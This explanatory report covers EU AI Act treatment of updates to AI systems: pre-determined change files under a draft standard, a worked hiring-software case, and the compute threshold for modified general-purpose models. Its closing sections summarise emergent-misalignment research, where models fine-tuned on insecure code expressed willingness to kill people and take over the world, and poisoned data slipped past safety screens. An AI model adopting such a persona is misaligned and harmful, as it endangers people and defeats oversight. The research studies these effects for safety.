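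Banks may have to do part of this work, because the provider often cannot see how borrowers later repay. If the provider cannot detect problems without the bank's help, it must include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where needed to reduce risk. The draft gives the provider no power to enforce these requirements, so a careful provider would also put them in the contract.

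### The file for pre-determined changes

Clause 9.3.4 describes how a provider can plan a change before release, much like the American change plan for medical devices. It can apply to systems that keep learning and to "other situations", which could include retraining by engineers. The provider can test the planned changes to make sure that they do not affect the intended purpose or increase risks. Its technical documentation can then include:

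- a description of each change and its expected effect on performance
- a way to identify the resulting versions
- a step-by-step procedure covering the data, test methods, numerical limits, release process, and any communication or training
- an impact assessment of the risks, how testing has reduced them, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative impact

The last item matters when several changes are safe separately but not together. Suppose the loan provider allows a difference of up to 3 percentage points between the accuracy for men and for women, and starts with a difference of 1 point. Adding either rent payments or phone bills alone would raise the difference to 2.2 points, which is within the limit. If the effects add up, adding both would raise it to 3.4 points, which exceeds the limit.

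A numerical limit also means little without a test method. Suppose the true difference is 2 points, and the provider tests each night's version on fresh records from 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose loans have ended. If the software is right about 84 per cent of the time, the standard error of the measured difference is:

√(2 × 0.84 × 0.16/1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The measured difference would exceed 3 points on about 27 per cent of nights, even though the true difference was within the limit. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, this would happen on about 3 per cent of nights. The draft does not set a sample size, so the provider must choose one that makes its limit useful.

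After making a change, the provider can explain it in the instructions for use. The draft recommends including the system's current performance, the data used for the change, the validation evidence and how users will learn about the change. But these instructions go to the bank, and applicants may never see them.

### Optional wording in the draft

Most of clause 9.3.4 uses the verb "can". In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, while the draft itself explains in a note that "can" represents a possibility. CMS includes clause 9.3.4 among the draft's "mandated processes", but the wording does not support this. The draft's main rules on change compare as follows:

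| Clause in the October 2025 draft | What it covers | Main verb | Provision matched in draft Annex ZA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.4 | Testing, including for changes that are not substantial | Shall | Article 17(1)(c) and (d) |
| 9.1.1 | Identifying versions | Shall, but "should" for links to models and datasets | None |
| 9.2 | Controlling supplied components | Shall | Article 17(1)(l) |
| 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 | Controlling changes, reviewing them and taking action | Shall | Article 17(1)(a) |
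| 9.3.4 | Pre-determined changes | Can | None |
| 9.4 | Post-market monitoring | Shall | Articles 17(1)(h) and 72 |

The draft's Annex ZA leaves out clause 9.3.4, so a provider gains no presumption of conformity from writing a file under that clause, however good the file is, and doesn't need one to keep the presumption from the other clauses. The annex's table also leaves out Article 43(4), the Act's exception for predetermined changes to systems that continue to learn. An authority could therefore accept that a provider has a sound quality management system and still conclude that the provider described a particular change too vaguely to use the exception.

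That exception applies only to changes that the provider has described in its technical documentation, so the optional wording gives providers less freedom than it appears to. Clause 9.3.2 of the draft is stricter and requires the technical documentation to reflect all versions of the product, including pre-determined changes. However, a provider could comply with that clause in a few lines, without the limits, test methods and combined effects that the full file would give.

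### What the published standard changed

The published standard covers continuous learning and modifications in separate clauses, whereas the draft covered both in clause 9.3. This makes it easier to distinguish a system that retrains itself from one whose engineers release a new version. The scope is also more specific. According to iTeh Standards, the final standard is "primarily intended" for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service, a phrase missing from the draft's scope.

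A separate clause on continuous learning does not make the file compulsory. CEN-CENELEC's announcement mentions "life cycle control" and documentation, but it does not describe the rules for pre-determined changes or show whether "can" became "shall". A provider therefore has to check the published text to see which verb the clause uses and whether Annex ZA now includes the clause. If the verb is still "can", a provider may follow the standard without writing a detailed file. If it is "shall" but Annex ZA omits the clause, a provider needs the file to follow the standard in full, but the file does not itself give a presumption of conformity.

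### Who sets the limits

Even if the file were compulsory, the provider would still choose the acceptance limits that the draft requires for tests. Risks have to remain acceptable "as determined by the provider's AI risk management system", and the provider also defines what counts as a breach during monitoring. Two loan companies could follow the same procedures while one allowed a difference of 3 points between men and women and the other allowed 10. Smith's rule against arbitrary choices prevents a provider from leaving out a required process, but it does not set the limits.

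A standard that covers every kind of high-risk AI could hardly set these numerical limits, since different uses need different ones. The companion standards on risk, bias and accuracy could narrow the choice for particular uses, but a provider would still need to decide which limits suit its own system.

Defenders of the standard can also point out that the duties on risk management and post-market monitoring apply whether or not the provider writes a file. If the loan software's difference in accuracy grows to 5 points, the provider has to evaluate the risk and correct any failure to comply. It cannot use the fact that clause 9.3.4 was optional as an excuse. If it claims that a difference of 10 points is acceptable, an authority can ask for the evidence and reject the claim.

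These duties are a good answer to the fear that providers could ignore harmful changes, but they cannot fully replace limits set in advance. A provider that has set no limits can look at the result first and then find reasons to accept it.

### Reactions from standards bodies, consumers and business

CEN-CENELEC, the organisations that produced EN 18286, say in their announcement that companies now have a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than their promotional statement that the standard "changes everything".

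The consumer organisation ANEC took part in the drafting from the start and argued for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The expected result, according to the article, is "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". Whether consumers get these safeguards after an update will depend partly on the limits that providers choose, and the draft does not require providers to publish those limits.

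CMS considers the draft an "auditable blueprint" and expects that most organisations with an ISO management system can adapt their existing one instead of starting again. It advises businesses to set up a pre-determined change procedure for any AI system that keeps learning. This is sensible even if the procedure is optional, because a provider without one will struggle to show which changes it had planned. Small companies may find the work harder. Smith reports that the drafters paid some attention to avoiding requirements unsuitable for them, but the draft has no lighter rules based on company size.

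The way Europe writes these standards has also drawn criticism. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to be more open about the work. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained during her inquiry that it reviews each finished standard and cites it only after a positive assessment. That review gave the Commission a chance to object to EN 18286 if it thought the rules on planned changes were too loose.

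## A hiring system put through the rules, change by change

A case in Schnurr's paper for CERRE shows how hard the AI Act's test for a substantial modification can be to apply. A retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the retailer and the vendor then change it in several ways. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no court or authority has decided a case like this, and any answer has to come from the wording of the Act.

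The vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The vendor assessed the software only for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a set list of competencies. The software is high-risk even though a recruiter picks from the ranking. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

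*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes hiring software that relies on another company's general-purpose model. The software extracts the relevant facts from CVs and job descriptions, turns them into a form it can compare, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A change at any of these steps can alter whose application a recruiter reads.

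| Change | Who makes it | Could the vendor have planned for it? | Evidence that would decide | Substantial modification? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use for internal promotions | Retailer | Yes, by assessing promotion as a purpose | The purpose stated in the vendor's documents | Yes, fairly clearly |
| Video analysis | Retailer | Yes, by testing it before release | Whether the first assessment covered video | Yes, fairly clearly |
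| Extension to all job roles | Retailer | Yes, by testing other roles | The stated purpose, and accuracy for each kind of job | Disputed |
| Yearly retraining on fresh data | Retailer | Yes, with limits and a test method | Results overall and for each group | No, if planned and within the limits; otherwise disputed |
| New scoring weights and cut-off | Retailer | Yes, by testing a range of settings | Shortlisting rates for each group at the new settings | Disputed outside the tested range |
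| New underlying model | Vendor | Partly, since nobody can test a future model | The same applications scored by both models | Probably, if accuracy changes significantly and there was no plan |
| Edited prompt | Vendor | Partly, for edits that leave the criteria alone | The same applications scored before and after | Depends on the edit |

### Internal promotions and video analysis

The retailer's human resources (HR) department starts using the software to evaluate employees for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. It also adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos and recommends who would fit the job. Schnurr thinks these changes together are likely to be a substantial modification if they were not anticipated in the first assessment. Either change would probably be enough on its own.

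The documents answer the question about promotions, because the vendor assessed the software for outside applicants and Annex III lists promotion decisions as a separate use. The new data also create a risk that nobody has assessed, since attendance records could lower the scores of employees who have been ill or on parental leave. The retailer becomes the provider of its version and has to do the new conformity assessment. The vendor might never hear about the change, as Schnurr finds that the Act does not directly require a customer to tell the original provider about a modification.

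With video, the purpose may stay the same, so the answer depends on whether the change affects compliance. It almost certainly does, because the vendor tested the software on written applications, which can't show whether it treats people fairly when they have a strong accent, facial paralysis or a cheap camera.

If the video feature infers emotions, a new assessment won't make it legal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the Act's prohibited practices, and that ban took effect in February 2025. It would be risky for a retailer to argue that an applicant isn't in its workplace yet, and that defence clearly fails for employees seeking promotion.

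### Extension to all job roles

Suppose instead that the retailer keeps the software as it is but uses it to rank applicants for every job it advertises, including accountants and warehouse managers. Read literally, the definition of substantial modification doesn't cover this, because it requires a change to the system. The retailer could also argue that it is still using the software for recruitment. Schnurr wants the Commission to explain how large an expansion within one listed use has to be before it counts as a substantial modification.

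The stronger argument is that the purpose has changed, because the vendor assessed the software only for entry-level shop jobs. Even if that argument failed, the retailer would be breaking the Act's separate rule that deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested how often language models chose the better-qualified of two candidates. The results varied by job, and the models did worse when the two CVs were similar. Good results for shop assistants are therefore weak evidence that the software can rank accountants.

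### Yearly retraining

The HR department retrains the model each year on the previous twelve months of applications. This is the easiest change to plan because the schedule and the kind of data are known. If the vendor described the retraining in its first assessment and set limits in advance, a new version that stays within them is a routine update. Without such a plan, someone has to decide whether a small shift in accuracy between groups affects compliance, and the Act sets no threshold for this.

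New data can also repeat an old mistake. The retailer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, and the previous version helped decide whom it hired. If that version wrongly gave low scores to applicants over 50, the new data will contain few successful employees over 50 to correct the error.

In a retraining plan, the vendor has to make a promise about versions that do not exist yet. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) suggests that providers state an upper bound on the probability that a retrained model will fall below a declared standard. A low bound takes many trials to establish. If the vendor runs its retraining procedure ten times and all ten versions pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Bringing that bound below 5 per cent would take 59 passes in a row.

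### New weights and a lower cut-off

The vendor's settings page lets the retailer change how much each competency counts and the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The vendor evidently expected customers to use the page, but that doesn't mean anyone tested the software at every position of a slider that runs from 0 to 100.

Lowering the cut-off rejects fewer people but can widen the gap between older and younger applicants. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people under 50 and 200 people over 50 apply. At a cut-off of 70, the software shortlists 80 of the younger applicants and 60 of the older ones, so an older applicant is 75 per cent as likely as a younger one to reach a recruiter. At a cut-off of 60, it shortlists 120 and 70, so an older applicant is only 58 per cent as likely.

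No code, training data or version number has changed, but *Update Opacity* (2026) includes new thresholds among the changes that can matter for a conformity assessment. It applies the usual test of whether they were planned and whether they affect compliance. The vendor could avoid most of the uncertainty by testing a range of settings, say cut-offs from 65 to 75, and locking the page to that range.

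### The vendor's new model

The vendor then replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer version, which significantly affects how accurately the software predicts who will suit the job. Schnurr's answer depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update. A vendor can foresee that its supplier will eventually retire a model, but it can't test a successor that doesn't exist yet. It could still plan for the change by naming the tests that any replacement must pass.

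Those tests need to cover more than average accuracy, because the same score can mean different things from different models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that the cut-offs for shortlisting an applicant ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the language model. If the retailer left its own cut-off at 60, a change of model could make the shortlist much longer or shorter. The paper recommends that hiring teams calibrate the software on their own job profiles, for instance through small pilot studies.

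The vendor will have to produce most of this evidence itself. Punzi and colleagues point out that the supplier of a general-purpose model is required to give its business customers only part of the documentation it prepares for the authorities, and can leave out details of the training process and the reasons for design choices. But the vendor can keep a set of test job applications, run them through both models and count the decisions that differ. It has to do this, or at least save the old model's answers, before the supplier withdraws the old model.

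### An edited prompt

Schnurr lists the prompt among the places where changes happen, but his hiring case does not include a change to it. Suppose the vendor corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions it sends to the model with each CV. A week later it adds the sentence "Prefer applicants without gaps in their employment." Both edits take seconds, but the new sentence could push parents and carers down the ranking. It adds a criterion that the vendor never assessed, so there is a good case that it is a substantial modification.

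The vendor can't always recognise a risky edit by reading it. All four models in *Can AI Judge You?* were more likely to pick the stronger of two CVs when it came second. An edit that only reversed the order of the CVs could therefore change the result.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the wording and layout of CVs but not the qualifications. Of the small open models they tested, the one best at identifying stronger candidates still reversed 29.6 per cent of its decisions. They altered the CVs rather than the instructions, but their results are a good reason to rerun the tests after even a minor edit to the instructions.

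### Small losses that add up

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose accuracy means the share of applications on which the software and a panel of experienced recruiters agree about who belongs on the shortlist. It starts at 90 per cent. The vendor releases an update every month, and its rule allows each version to be up to 1 percentage point less accurate than the one before. Every update loses half a point, so all twelve pass:

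90 − 12 × 0.5 = 84 per cent

The number of wrong decisions in every 10,000 applications has risen from 1,000 to 1,600, although no update broke the rule. If the vendor had compared each update with the version it originally assessed, using the same limit, the first two updates, at 89.5 and 89 per cent, would have passed, and the third, at 88.5 per cent, would have failed.

Medical statisticians call this kind of decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software under several approval rules. Accuracy regularly declined under simple rules, such as comparing each update only with the current version or only with the original.

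Comparing each update with the original version works in the example because the software only gets worse. If its accuracy had first risen to 94 per cent, a later update could have cut it to 89 per cent and still passed. The FDA deals with that problem by advising that medical devices be compared with both the original and the latest version.

Repeated testing creates another problem, because a bad update can pass by luck. If each bad update has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twelve passes is 46 per cent. Feng and colleagues designed rules that limit errors over the whole series of tests. In simulations, these rules controlled the decline without blocking many useful updates, but the simulations assumed that the population stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) cautions that such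 guarantees can fail when the data shift, as they would if a recession brought in applicants with different backgrounds.

It is unclear how the AI Act treats such a decline if the vendor planned each update. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) asks whether continuous drift can count as a collection of changes that the provider determined in advance, and notes that the Commission has not addressed the question. The vendor could avoid relying on the answer by limiting the total loss as well as the loss from each update.

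### How many test applications a small loss requires

A limit is useful only if the vendor can tell when an update has crossed it. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 to 88 per cent, and the vendor tests the old and new versions on separate sets of applications. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5 per cent two-sided significance) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall (80 per cent power). The number of applications needed for each version is:

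n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.90 and p₂ is 0.88, which gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 applications per version. Detecting a single monthly loss of half a point would take about 58,000, while detecting the whole fall from 90 to 84 per cent would take only about 490. The vendor is therefore much more likely to notice the decline if it compares the latest version with the original.

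Small changes are much harder to detect in small groups. If one applicant in twenty has a disability, a test of 3,800 applications includes about 190 disabled applicants. The vendor would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 88 per cent among them, and could reliably detect only a fall to about 80 per cent or lower. To get 3,800 disabled applicants from the ordinary flow of applications, it would need 76,000 applications for each version.

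So a finding of "no significant difference" for such a group is weak evidence that an update has not affected compliance. The vendor could instead have to show that the loss is no more than 2 points, using the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval as in the feeding tube example. But with 190 disabled applicants per version, even an update that changed nothing would pass this test only about one time in ten.

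The vendor can save work by running both versions on the same applications, because then only the decisions that differ matter. Suppose a light retraining turns 3 per cent of decisions from right to wrong and corrects another 1 per cent. The vendor would need about 780 applications to detect the 2-point loss in accuracy. If a new model turns 11 per cent wrong and corrects 9 per cent, the loss is the same but the vendor needs about 3,900 applications, roughly half the 7,600 it would need for two separate sets.

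The vendor can also write artificial CVs for small groups, as Chen and Xiao did for different levels of competence. These CVs are cheap and useful for finding obvious faults, but they show only how the software treats the differences the vendor thought to include.

A vendor could also send some real applicants to the new version and the rest to the old one. Schnurr notes that the law could treat this either as research on a new version or as use of a modified system, which could require a new conformity assessment. The Act allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor would usually do better to test the new version on past applications first, since a mistake there can't lose anyone a job.

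### The incentive to assess broadly

The vendor could settle many of these disputes in advance by broadening its first assessment. It could state that the software is for all recruitment and promotion, describe yearly retraining, allow a wide range of cut-offs and set tests for replacement models. Feng and colleagues saw a similar incentive in an early FDA proposal for change plans, under which a company would benefit from listing as many future changes as the agency allowed.

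A broad assessment should require more evidence. If the vendor claims that the software works for twelve kinds of job and wants to detect a 2-point loss in each, it needs about 46,000 applications per version. Because the vendor assesses itself, it could list twelve kinds of job, test only three and hear no objection unless an authority investigated. Applicants benefit from a broad assessment only if the vendor has done the tests.

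### Schnurr's proposals for routine updates

Schnurr's suggestions for the Commission's guidelines would help with several of these changes. Under his criteria, video analysis would count as a risky new function, and the lower cut-off could count as risky because of its effect on older applicants. The vendor could also use his typology of changes as a reminder to check prompts and settings as well as the model.

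If the Commission also adopted Schnurr's lists of examples, it could classify retraining within declared limits as a routine change and adding video as a substantial one. Schnurr wants engineers and product teams to be able to use this guidance, which is sensible because they often decide whether to report a change.

He would generally leave routine updates outside the test so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Because small changes can add up, he suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether a series of updates together amounts to a substantial modification, and that it weigh this against the extra burden on providers. He does not propose how often to reassess or how much evidence to require.

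CERRE's members include companies with an interest in the outcome, such as Microsoft, which owns the recruitment network LinkedIn. A lenient rule for routine updates would benefit these companies, but periodic reassessment would give them more work, so the proposals do not simply follow their interests.

Reassessment would be a heavy burden if it meant repeating everything. Punzi and colleagues wrote a checklist for recruitment software with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It has 94 items and 488 questions, and a small vendor would struggle to answer them all every year.

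A lighter version would require a yearly comparison of the current software with the last assessed version, and a full assessment only if the comparison showed a problem. About 490 applications per version would be enough to detect the fall from 90 to 84 per cent, and the vendor should already have much of the data from its post-market monitoring. But those 490 would include only about 25 disabled applicants, too few to reliably detect a fall of less than about 30 percentage points among them, so the vendor would have to collect extra cases for small groups.

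## The EU compute threshold for modified general-purpose models, and what fine-tuning experiments show

The hiring software in the previous section runs on another company's general-purpose AI model, and the AI Act has separate rules for such models. A model's provider must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. Unlike the postponed rules for high-risk systems, these duties already apply, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

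Many companies train someone else's model further on their own examples, and the result may behave differently from the model that the original provider documented. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission bases this on how much computing power the further training uses. Since early 2025, though, researchers have repeatedly changed models' behaviour with fine-tuning runs that use very little computing power.

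### A third of the original training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. This category is for the most advanced models, whose providers must also evaluate and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

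A company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

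Above the threshold, the modifier usually has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission promised to review them when experience or technology made this necessary. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have revised them.

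### What the threshold means in practice

For large language models of the usual design, the Commission gives an approximate formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore took about:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

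Suppose a company fine-tunes this model on 6,000 examples of about 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in total. It uses less than a millionth of the compute that would make it a provider:

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold, if the company knows the original figure | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback threshold, if it does not | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
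| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples | 3 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The number of parameters is the same before and after further training, so it cancels out of the compute ratio. A company reaches the threshold when it has used a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and it wanted to treat companies that modify either kind alike.

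The Commission's other method estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they run and the share of their capacity in use. A single chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half capacity would take 43 minutes to do the fine-tuning and about 135 years to reach the threshold.

The fallback is usually stricter than the real threshold, because most models in each category took more compute to train than the category's minimum. In the example, the fallback is 63 times lower. When a developer keeps its training figures secret, its customers therefore usually face a lower threshold, though one still far above the compute an ordinary fine-tune uses. It is unclear whether a company must add up successive modifications, but the company in the example would have to repeat its fine-tune about 1.7 million times for the total to reach the threshold.

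### Later versions by the original developer

The threshold does not apply to the company that developed the model. In the Commission's view, a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which it learns its general abilities from data. Everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same life cycle. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the final version makes this explicit.

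The legal effect of the same training therefore depends on who does it. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model trains it on another 6 trillion tokens, it still counts as the same model, but a customer who does this becomes the provider of a modified model. The name the developer chooses doesn't affect whether a model counts as new. Claude Opus 4.1 would be the same model as Claude Opus 4 if Anthropic built both from one pre-training run, and a new model if it did not.

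The Commission's reason is that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, because developers compress models, merge their weights and train one model on another's output. The developer also stays responsible, because it must keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire life cycle. One drawback is that a developer could release a much-changed version in 2026 and still use the later deadline if it came from the original pre-training run.

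When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear who is modifying it. The Commission decides case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be important. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the change could count as part of the original model's life cycle, even though the customer chose the training data.

### When the Code of Practice requires an updated safety report

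For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply with the Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces risks. For each model, it also gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

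The rules for updating the report are in Measure 7.6, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer that materially change what the model can do or tends to do
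- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable

If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip this update if the model has not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed.

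Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it defines in its framework, for instance after a certain time or amount of training. It must also review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that it isn't complying with the framework.

These rules cover several kinds of change that a compute threshold misses, such as giving a model a new tool, which requires no training. They count a model's "propensities", or what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. But the developer decides what is "material", much as an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 decides what is "significant". The code binds only its signatories, although the Commission warns that other providers may face more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

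### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025, five months before the Commission published its guidelines, Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* how far the effects of a small fine-tune can spread. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on what *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. They then asked the models about subjects unrelated to code.

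In some answers, GPT-4o expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards for their interesting results, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The second figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved, because nobody had picked those questions for their answers.

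*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment's two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Fine-tuning on code, even insecure code, was therefore not enough to cause the change. It mattered that the assistant in the examples gave users unsafe code without a good reason.

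These controls are also the clearest evidence against relying on compute alone. Two fine-tuning runs of the same length on the same model use the same compute whether they train on secure or insecure code, so both fall on the same side of any compute threshold.

### How often other researchers found the effect

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, reproduced the result on GPT-4o and extended it to other subjects. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for companies to catch by reading their training data.

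Very small changes to a model can produce emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues with producing it through low-rank adapters, the small add-on files that many companies use for fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect even with an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible kind.

However, the effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o and of each of 12 open models on secure code and another on insecure code, then had them complete 240 sentences. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship, while the insecure-code version described confronting the person with a gun. An AI judge scored the completions, and the researchers counted a model as misaligned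 only if its insecure-code version did significantly worse than its secure-code version.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs. One of these was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the same size as the model in the worked example. Larger models were generally more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and loss of alignment.

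Size can't fully explain the effect, because one of the strongest results in the original experiment came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with only 32 billion parameters. The training material matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested did worse on the same sentences. Some of this decline was to be expected, because the test includes questions about people's safety, a subject close to what the medical data taught.

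*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a more sceptical account. The researchers again induced misalignment, but found the effect sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. A difference in response length explained most of why a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. This weakens the claim that fine-tuning changes something deep and stable in a model, but a company whose own training data may have such quirks still has reason for concern.

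### Why a narrow fine-tune might spread

According to one group of explanations, the misaligned behaviour is a role that the model can already play. A language model learns from the writing of many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Training it to give harmful answers without an innocent reason may strengthen the malicious role in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the effect to such a persona, which the model represents internally before fine-tuning. This explanation fits the educational control, in which the same kind of code came with an innocent reason. Soligo and colleagues found similar patterns of internal activity in separately fine-tuned models, and could use a pattern from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

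*Re-Emergent Misalignment* explains the effect as an erosion of the model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment. They caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Both explanations could be partly right, because weakening the safety training may let the malicious role appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the breadth of the effect as an open question in November 2026.

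### Stopping early, mixing data and screening it

Schreiber and Goldstein also looked for ways to avoid the problem by testing copies of each model saved every few steps during training. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task and showed no measurable misalignment. At 128 examples per step, it had trained on about 1,000 examples by then. The full run used about 5,000, and the resulting model was not safe on this test.

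Stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill in five of the seven affected runs on code, but in none of the runs on medical data. Customers who fine-tune through a developer's online service may not have access to copies of the model from partway through training, so the study also tested a much lower learning rate on GPT-4o. A lower rate makes each training step change the weights less. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

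Another method is to mix harmful or doubtful examples with ordinary conversations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on data that was half ordinary chat and half bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Five showed almost no broader misalignment, but the sixth gave misaligned answers 18 per cent of the time.

A low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions does not prove that the misalignment has gone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three mitigations reduced misalignment, but some still appeared in particular contexts, including harmless ones. Early stopping has a similar weakness. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour on their early-stopped models, one stayed close to its safe counterpart, but another behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned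 version.

Screening training data also has limits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data to poisoned data can make the result worse.

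### Measuring compute or behaviour

The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It uses compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily, and because a simple test spares many companies a difficult assessment. A company can also work out before training whether it will become a provider, which a test of the model's behaviour would show only afterwards. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold leaves out most fine-tuning, so that developers can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". In the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold now and expects the number to grow.

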